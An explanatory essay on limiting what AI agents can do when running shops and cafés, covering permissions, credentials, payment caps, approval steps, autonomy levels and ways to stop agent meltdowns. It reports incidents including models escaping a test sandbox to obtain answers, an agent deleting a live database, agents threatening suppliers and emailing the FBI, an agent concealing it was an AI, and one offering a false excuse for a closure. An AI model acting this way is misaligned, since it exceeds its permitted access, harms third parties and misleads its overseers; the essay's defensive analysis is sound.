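Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its task requires. A shop agent that doesn't need the payroll files should have no way to open them. This is the most dependable safeguard, since an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. The hard part is deciding what the task requires. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks for suggestions on how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an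 agent will need to do, but does not offer an answer.

Permissions also go out of date. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners imagine a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. The company reviews these permissions only once, at the start. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. An escalating agent with the same access could do this damage without an attacker.

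People sometimes give an agent the wrong access by mistake. According to ICAEW, the Financial Times reported that an AI coding agent disrupted an Amazon cloud system for 13 hours in December 2025. Amazon rejected this account and blamed a "misconfigured role", a mistake in access settings that it said could happen with any developer tool. If Amazon is right, the incident is a reason for companies to check their settings more carefully, but it doesn't justify giving agents more access.

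Another safeguard is to use separate credentials for testing and for the live (production) system, so that a mistake during a test can't affect real data. As the PocketOS case shows, this only helps if the agent can't find the live credentials.

One solution is to keep credentials in a separate program, so that the agent never sees them. To restart a server, for example, the agent sends a request to this program, which checks it, adds the credential and sends the command. The program should check every request, because an approval given at the start of a job may be wrong an hour later. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends credentials that expire when the job ends, which makes a key left in an old file useless.

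Even this can fail if an agent finds an unintended opening. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes how OpenAI models in a hacking test used a previously unknown software flaw to leave their sandbox, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. An agent in a meltdown would probably be less resourceful than those models, which were coherently pursuing a goal, but the incident is still a good reason to use more than one barrier.

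### Messages to other people

An email program with a list of allowed recipients sends messages to the addresses on the list and holds the rest for review. Such a list would have stopped the email to the FBI and the thank-you message to Rob Pike. It would not have stopped Claude 3.5 Haiku's threats to its own supplier, whose address would have been on the list.

For known contacts, the owner therefore needs to limit the number and kind of messages. Two emails a day to any one supplier would be plenty for a small shop. The agent could place routine orders through a fixed form, while the program holds any free-text messages. This can fail too, because an agent could put its accusation in the form's box for delivery notes.

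The list also fails if the agent can edit it or send messages another way. An agent with a web browser can use a company's contact form or register a new email account, as Willison realised the AI Village agents could.

Delayed sending holds each message for a set time, during which the owner or the agent can cancel it. This gives the agent time to discover a mistake. If a complaint about a missing delivery waits until the evening, the goods may arrive first. But a delay doesn't help if nobody checks the delivery again, and Haiku never did. It would be safer for the program to cancel the complaint automatically when the goods arrive.

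IMDA includes sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need approval. Requiring approval for every email would soon cause approval fatigue, so it makes more sense to require it only for emails that are unusual or go to strangers. Public posts, such as MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh, should also require approval, because an accusation can spread before anyone takes it down.

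### Payments

A limit on each payment stops a single large mistake, but an agent can still lose a lot of money through many small ones. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted by TechTarget, points out that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse with further actions based on it. A daily limit caps how much the agent can spend this way in a day.

Payment companies have built similar limits into their systems. Under Stripe's *Shared payment tokens*, a seller receives a token instead of the card number, and the token has a maximum amount and an expiry time. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* can also tie a payment to one merchant and a single use. In Stripe's system, however, the agent can set the maximum. If the language model chooses that figure, the limit does not protect against the model's own mistakes, so the owner should set it in advance.

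Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, requires other companies to check the limits. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the steps for a purchase while the user is away:

1. The agent drafts a mandate, a statement of what it may buy and how much it may spend.
2. The user approves the mandate on a screen that runs on ordinary software, not a language model.
3. The agent fills a basket and signs a second mandate for that exact purchase.
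4. The company that holds the user's payment details compares the payment with the user's limits before it releases a payment credential.
5. The seller compares the basket with the limits and returns an error if it doesn't fit.

According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user can restrict who receives the money, the size of a payment and the total budget.

Critics say that this system records purchases without preventing unwanted ones. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys the shirt anyway, using account access that the user approved weeks earlier. The shop, the payment service and the agent's provider all have accurate records, but no record connects the charge to the instruction.

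If the shop had required an AP2 mandate, it should have refused to sell the shirt, because the user never approved a mandate. The agent could buy it only because the shop accepted the older access. Fortune's headline for the article is therefore too strong in calling Google's system "no help" with a purchase the user didn't approve. Luitel's own criticism is narrower and correct: AP2 doesn't specify who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the evidence.

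AP2 also can't check whether a purchase is needed. If an escalating agent orders cola for a shop a third time from an approved supplier, the order may fit every limit the user set, even if the shop doesn't need more. The protocol is also unfinished, and its website says working groups at FIDO, an industry association, will continue to develop it.

*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposal for compensating users. Its designers include researchers from Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Under the standard, a neutral account holds the agent provider's fee until the agent has done the work. The provider also puts up collateral before its agent can handle a user's money, and an insurer can agree to cover losses for a premium. These measures would repay users for an agent's mistakes but wouldn't prevent them.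 Insurers would also find it hard to price the risk without reliable figures on how often agents fail.

### Deletion, backups and approval

Many deletions don't have to be final. A tool can move files to a bin and empty it a month later. Railway introduced a similar delay of 48 hours after the PocketOS incident. For everything else, the owner needs a backup that the agent can't reach, under a different credential and preferably in a different account. In the PocketOS incident, the agent could reach the company's recent backups.

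A backup can also be too old, or fail when someone needs it, so the owner should practise restoring from it. Even with a perfect backup, a business still loses the hours it spends without its data.

An approval step is the last chance to stop an irreversible action. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. IMDA recommends keeping approval requests short and clear.

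When an escalating agent writes its own approval request, it will present its false belief as a fact. A shop owner might approve "Report theft of $90 by supplier" but would reject the same request if it said "Report a supplier whose delivery is due by 6 p.m. today". The program should therefore fill in the request from the order records, not from the agent's account.

### A delivery that isn't missing

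Suppose a shop agent has $1,000 in the bank, an email account and a login for its main supplier's website. The supplier lets the shop buy up to $3,000 of goods on credit. A $90 order of drinks is due on Monday. At 8 a.m. that day, the agent finds no drinks in storage and concludes that the supplier has kept the money. In fact, the delivery van will come at 3 p.m.

Under open permissions, the agent emails an accusation to the supplier and gets no reply within half an hour. It pays $400 for an emergency order from a wholesaler it found online, but the wholesaler turns out to be a fraud. It spends the other $600 on a debt recovery service. It then uses all the credit to stock up on fresh food in case the supplier closes the account. By the time the drinks arrive at 3 p.m., it has also reported the supplier to the police and warned other shops in a public post.

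If nobody refunds the payments and the food spoils, the worst direct loss is:

$1,000 in cash + $3,000 in debt = $4,000

That is four times what the agent had in the bank. The supplier might also drop the shop as a customer or sue over the post, and those costs have no fixed limit. The figure is the most these permissions allow rather than a forecast, since no known meltdown has included a payment.

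Now suppose the owner has set limits. The agent can pay only approved suppliers, up to $100 at a time and $200 in any 24 hours. The supplier has switched off the credit at the owner's request. All messages except standard orders wait for approval, and the owner checks the shop at 6 p.m. each day.

The agent makes the same mistake at 8 a.m. and writes the same accusation, but the program holds the accusation. The payment to the fraudulent wholesaler fails because that firm isn't on the list. The agent still places two unnecessary $100 orders with approved suppliers, which the program allows. At 6 p.m. the owner deletes the accusation and finds that the shop has ordered too many drinks. The shop loses at most $200, and probably much less, since it can sell the drinks later.

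That figure depends on the daily check. In general:

worst payment loss = the smaller of (money the agent can reach) and (daily limit × days until someone steps in)

If the owner goes on holiday, the agent could spend the whole $1,000 in five days. Moving $700 to an account the agent can't access would cap the loss at $300, however long the owner is away.

Small details of the rules matter too. If the daily limit reset at midnight, the agent could spend $200 just before midnight and another $200 just after, or $400 between two checks. If the owner had forgotten about the credit, the agent could still have run up the $3,000 debt, because a limit on bank payments doesn't cover purchases on credit.

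The simplest safeguard is to deal with the mistake itself. The ordering program could block repeat orders and complaints until the delivery day is over and the agent has checked storage again. An experienced shopkeeper doesn't need this rule, because they know that a Monday delivery may come in the afternoon. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, makes the general point in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees.

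### What official bodies recommend

Official bodies agree that companies should restrict agents' access, but they differ on how much work to give agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners are the strictest, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. Under that advice, the shop agent might not be allowed to make any payments.

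IMDA is more permissive. It accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent when many are running, and recommends human approval at important points, such as purchases above an amount the user chooses. It also suggests that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns brokerage firms about agents that act without human approval or beyond the user's intended authority. It suggests that firms consider where to involve a person and how to restrict an agent's actions, but leaves the details to them. Existing rules, including the duty to supervise, still apply. These firms most commonly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them, which an agent can do with read-only tools.

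NIST has moved more slowly. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses to the February draft. In the notice for that November talk, the demonstration project is still "planned". Booth and colleagues limit the first stage to agents inside organisations and exclude those from untrusted outside sources, so it would do little to help a supplier threatened by another company's agent. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks aren't binding, though they often influence regulators and buyers.

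The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. As Luitel explains, it would also direct NIST to find or develop standards for verifying that a user authorized an agent. Records would help settle disputes, but they wouldn't stop an agent from sending an angry email.

### Do limits make agents useless?

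Few steps need approval under the permissions in the table, which matters because an agent that has to ask before every step saves its owner very little work. In the example, the agent can place its usual $90 orders alone, and the owner approves only new suppliers, complaints and unusually large purchases. Anthropic's finding that very few tool calls are irreversible also suggests that few steps need approval, except for agents that mostly write emails.

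Some companies already work this way. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, a law firm's summary of Singapore's revised guide, describes an IT support agent at the software company Dayos. The agent resets passwords on its own, and the company audits those actions biweekly. For moderately serious problems, the agent proposes a fix and waits for approval. It can't change anyone's permissions.

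GovTech, a Singapore government agency, was even more cautious with its coding agents, at first allowing them only for its own employees, on low-risk systems and without external tools. It used that period to build monitoring and a safe way to connect approved tools. These examples show that organisations can apply such limits in practice, but Rajah & Tann give no figures for how much work the agents saved.

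The objection is stronger for jobs that consist of dealing with strangers. The vending machine agents had to find wholesalers and negotiate with them, which would be impossible with a fixed list of contacts. A shop owner could let an agent request prices from five new wholesalers a day using a standard message, and require approval only before the first payment. Such a limit would hinder a sales or fundraising agent much more.

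Limits that are too tight can help trigger an escalation. At Andon Labs, letting the agent refund up to $5 per customer and $50 a day would have cost little and might have prevented the "payment apocalypse" messages. When a program holds an action, it should also tell the agent when a person will review the action and let the agent do other work in the meantime, so that the agent isn't left without a response, as the one that wrote to the FBI was.

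Limits can also make an agent more useful by letting its owner delegate more. Lichtenberg reports that the designers of the Agentic Risk Standard argue that people who can't cap their losses will give agents only low-risk tasks. For example, a shop owner who could lose $4,000 in a morning would have to check every order, but could let the agent place orders alone if the most it could lose were $200.

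## How long, and how independently, should an agent be left to run?

An agent can be left to run unchecked for as long as its owner could accept the worst it might do in that time. That could be a month for an agent that only reads stock records and writes a weekly report, but an agent that can permanently delete a live database shouldn't be left alone at all. In 2026 Andon Labs gave agents a shop, a café and an office job, but people still made more of the decisions than the headlines suggested.

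### Autonomy and permissions are separate settings

An agent's autonomy is how much it does without human involvement, which is separate from what its permissions allow it to do. An agent with a dozen powerful tools can be made to wait for approval at every step, and one with only two harmless tools can run unattended for weeks.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as the designer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. It defines five levels by the role left to the user. The shop examples here are invented.

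| Level | The person's role | A shop agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Drafts an order when the owner asks for one |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the owner, and either can take over a task |
| 3 | Consultant | Runs the shop, but regularly asks the owner for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a step that needs consent |
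| 5 | Observer | Never asks; the owner can only watch and switch it off |

For meltdowns, the step from level 4 to level 5 matters most. A level 4 agent that can't find its delivery can ask somebody. The vending machine agent that wrote to the FBI was in effect at level 5, with nobody watching.

Even a level 4 agent may go days without needing approval, so the owner also has to decide how often to check on it. In the Latent Space interview, Andon Labs' founders described waking up to find that two agents running Anthropic's office shop had been messaging each other all night. The messages from these older models had become existential and religious, full of capital letters and emojis. An evening check would have missed the problem, and by morning the agents had wasted hours of computing.

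If payments are the only risk, how long an owner can safely leave an agent alone depends on its daily spending limit. An owner who could bear to lose $600 and has set a limit of $200 a day can leave it for three days.

### The case for never allowing full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as they give agents more control. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond the limits its developers set. They favour agents that leave people with some control.

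The meltdowns support the general argument because agents rarely recovered on their own after going off on a tangent, and a person could have ended most of the episodes by pointing out that the goods had arrived.

These agents don't fit the definition of full autonomy well, though. The vending machine agents couldn't write code, so a ban on fully autonomous agents would not have covered them. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could run commands, but it was doing a routine job in an ordinary programming tool. In both cases, the agent acted on a false belief that nobody had checked.

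Keeping a person involved also helps only if the person pays attention, and Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown. Andon Labs calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage" on its company page on the site of Y Combinator, the start-up investor. The company wants to build organisations that run without people, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The testers' results are a good reason not to rely on approval alone, but catching about one dangerous command in seven is still useful.

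### How little a clean record proves

A more moderate position is to supervise an agent closely at first and give it more independence as its record grows, as employers do with new staff. But serious incidents are rare, so it takes a very long record to show that an agent is safe.

Suppose each run has the same chance p of a serious incident, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs in a row without an incident is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

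(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs, the true rate of serious incidents could still be as high as 1%. A company that let the agent do 10,000 jobs a year could then face 100 of them. To bring that upper limit down to 1 in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 clean runs.

The length of the runs also matters. If each of the 300 runs lasted a day, a 1% daily rate would mean a 26% chance of an incident in a month (1 − 0.99³⁰). The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed every incident, but Backlund told Latent Space that his team is probably missing some things in its agents' logs.

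The bound also applies only to the agent whose runs produced it. If the owner switches to a new model, the old runs are weaker evidence, because the new model may fail differently. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, was more honest than Opus 4.7 but more disorganised. Models also don't stay in service long enough to build up much of a record. A single agent doing one job a day would need more than eight years to reach 3,000 runs, but Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight months after Backlund and Petersson published their account of its meltdowns.

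The bound also stops applying when an agent is given new tools. Three hundred clean runs by an agent that reads stock levels are almost no evidence of how it will behave with access to a bank account. The same tools can also be riskier in a new setting, as when Summer Yue's agent moved from a dummy inbox to a real one.

A track record is useful mainly for finding agents that are clearly bad. Three incidents in the first 30 runs are a good reason to stop, but an agent with 30 clean runs could still have an incident rate of 10%. An owner who gives an agent more independence should do so one tool at a time, and return to closer checks whenever the model changes.

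### Independence within hard limits

The third position is to give agents independence now but cap what they can lose or break. Andon Labs' trials with real money come closest to testing this, although the first trial had few hard limits.

Bengt, the company's office agent, could send email and spend money without limits. It also had a phone number, a camera, internet access and a terminal for running code. As a safeguard, staff watched it closely. When they told it to make money, it signed up as both a worker and a customer on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to try to profit from the difference in prices. It also tried to sell simple graphics for $100 each.

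Andon Labs' post *Towards a happy future with AI employers* describes how the company asked its agent, Bengt, to assemble a gym. Bengt found a worker online, phoned him with instructions, watched him through its camera, and paid him ten times the minimum wage. It never told him that it was an AI or that it was watching. The worker, Vadim, had already guessed from its voice that it was an AI and had no complaints, but Andon Labs considers both omissions mistakes and says it will make sure the agent discloses both facts next time.

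Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given a shop in San Francisco, $100,000 and a corporate card, and told to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Luna also found painters on Yelp, according to Andon Labs' launch post, quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*.

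Petersson told USA Today that the agent had "full autonomy" apart from the lease, which people had to sign. Moneywise quotes that remark but reports that Andon's staff still approve significant purchases, which puts the agent at level 4. Andon Labs is also the workers' formal employer and guarantees their pay, so the agent can't leave them without wages.

The agent's worst known mistakes were quiet. Soon after the shop opened, visitors found it closed at the weekend, and the agent said it wanted to give the team a break. Backlund told Latent Space that it had in fact scheduled people to work, then lost track of its scheduling tool and started keeping the rota in its own notes, which became a mess. The reason it gave seems to have been an excuse for a closure it hadn't deliberately chosen.

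Later, a worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent gave warnings and arranged training for months, but it had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. Stan reports that Andon's staff eventually told it to search its memory for the policy and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. The agent then recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out. This involved more human input than Petersson described to Fortune, which was agents running businesses with no human making decisions.

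The only hint that Luna ever melted down is a headline about nobody turning up to work, AllMind's *An AI built a boutique with $100,000, then panicked*. The summary beneath it mentions a scheduling failure on the opening weekend but quotes nothing the agent wrote. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's own voice from 13 days after opening, lists vendors who stop replying and broken tools among the problems the agent is learning to deal with. Silence and failed tool calls triggered the early vending machine agents' meltdowns, so the post's calm tone is mildly encouraging, but a public post is a poor guide to how the agent behaves while it works.

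Mona has managed the Stockholm café since April 2026. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) says the agent runs on Google's Gemini. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) reports that Mona set the menu, hired staff, and handles ordering, finances and supplier contracts. Andon Labs kept the power to overrule Mona on pay, and a member of its team told the news agency AFP that the company would have stepped in if the salaries had been poor.

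Before the café opened, the agent bought a lot of tomatoes two weeks too early, and they rotted. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's own post about what the agent did next. It ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, and 120 eggs even though the café had no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, it suggested using a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

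Other mistakes affected people more. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, which carries the AFP report, quotes a barista whom the agent messages at all hours of the night. The agent also forgets his holiday requests and regularly asks him to pay for purchases himself. It applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with an invented sketch of a street it had never seen, according to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*.

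Apart from the "EMERGENCY" emails to suppliers about real orders, nothing published about the café resembles an escalation. If the agent really had no meltdown in the 208 days between 18 April and 12 November, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1.4% on the daily chance of one, so it could still have about five a year.

### Did the limits work?

Both businesses struggled, and the limits on money probably kept the losses manageable. Daily Sabah reported that by May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. In its first weeks it drew 50 to 80 customers a day. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the cost of running the model matched or exceeded sales. Luna's shop hadn't made a profit by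 August either.

The café was still open in November, so Andon Labs has presumably put in more money. A budget is a hard limit only if the people funding the agent refuse to add to it.

A spending cap did not protect the barista who was woken at night or the officials who received the sketch. In these trials, the harm that the limits failed to prevent came through messages, and it affected people outside the company or its lowest-ranking staff. Agents can still be given independence within limits, but the limits have to cover messages as well as money. The trials also had unusually attentive owners, whose business is studying agents. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced that it was opening its platform to others, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Some of the new users will probably watch their agents less closely.

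### Stopping the spiral itself

Limits reduce the damage from a meltdown but don't end it. Four measures could end one early: stopping the agent after repeated failures, restarting it with a fresh context, giving it access to a person who answers, and letting it give up. Each is used somewhere in some form, but no published experiment has compared agents with and without them during a meltdown.

Stopping the agent is the simplest option. Khanal and colleagues ended an attempt if the agent made the same tool call with the same content three times in six steps. They used this rule to control costs and did not measure whether it helped. They also sent at most three reminders to an agent that replied in plain text, then ended the attempt. In the vending machine test, that limit on reminders would have cut off o3-mini after a few useless sentences instead of about 1,300 messages, and ended the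 Sonnet run soon after message 391 instead of at 1,076. It would not have stopped the email to the FBI, because the agent was still using its tools properly at that point. A better trigger for a shop would be three failed attempts to achieve the same thing, such as stocking the machine, whatever tools the agent used.

Stopping the agent also has to leave the business in a safe state. If a café's agent halts at 7 a.m., the baristas still need to know who is working and the milk order still has to go out. The program should keep placing approved routine orders, hold everything else and alert a person.

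Restarting an agent removes the pages of alarmed text that it would otherwise keep reading. Khanal and colleagues propose saving the agent's progress when a meltdown begins, then continuing from the last verified point with an empty context, but they haven't tested this. They also estimate that splitting a long task into short ones, and restarting between them, could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% towards 92.9%, its rate on short ones.

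That estimate is too optimistic, because every part has to succeed. If a job has four independent parts, the chance of completing all of them is:

0.929⁴ ≈ 74%

This is worse than leaving the agent to do the whole job at once. The picture changes if something checks each part and lets a fresh agent retry it once. The chance of failing a part twice is 0.071², or about 0.5%, so the chance of completing the job becomes:

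(1 − 0.071²)⁴ ≈ 98%

The true gain would be smaller, because real checks miss some failures and an agent that fails a part once is more likely to fail it again. Nearly all of the gain comes from the checking, so a restart without a check may achieve little. Testing this would be cheap, since each attempt in the study cost about half a cent.

A new session also needs accurate information about the agent's situation. Lobstar Wilde gave away 52 million tokens after a restart because it had lost track of its balance. The program should load the bank balance, the open orders and the schedule from the systems that hold them rather than copy over all the agent's notes, since Luna's rota went wrong in its notes. It is easier to plan for restarts when first building the agent. Backlund recalled that the first version of the office shop reused the simulation's code, which made the agent annoyingly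 hard to restart.

A person who answers an agent can give it the fact it lacks. This worked with the eggs, and one question got Luna to find the policy it had forgotten. It failed with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ignored the helpdesk's reply and published its plea anyway. So a contact is most useful early, before the agent has written pages about its crisis. The contact also needs set working hours, and the agent needs permission to wait for them. Otherwise someone like the barista in Stockholm ends up doing the job.

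Another agent is a weak substitute for human oversight. Andon Labs made its chief executive agent strict about prices, but the shop agent kept talking it into exceptions. The two divided the work better with newer models, but the shop agent once paid for something before reading the chief executive's order not to buy it.

The last measure is to give the agent a permitted way to give up. The Sonnet agent decided to close its business and keep the remaining money, a defensible choice for an agent that believed it was failing, but it had no way to do so. A tool that paused the business and handed it to a person might have ended the run there, with most of the $500 left.

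Agents could also quit too easily. Khanal and colleagues gave every agent a tool for ending its attempt, and on the longest tasks, 25% of GLM-4.5 Air's attempts ended before it had completed the first part. The study doesn't separate agents that chose to stop from those that were cut off, so we can't tell how many of these attempts ended because the agent quit. An owner can limit the harm from needless quitting by requiring the agent to give a reason and list its unfinished work when it uses the tool, so that a person can send it back if it should have continued.
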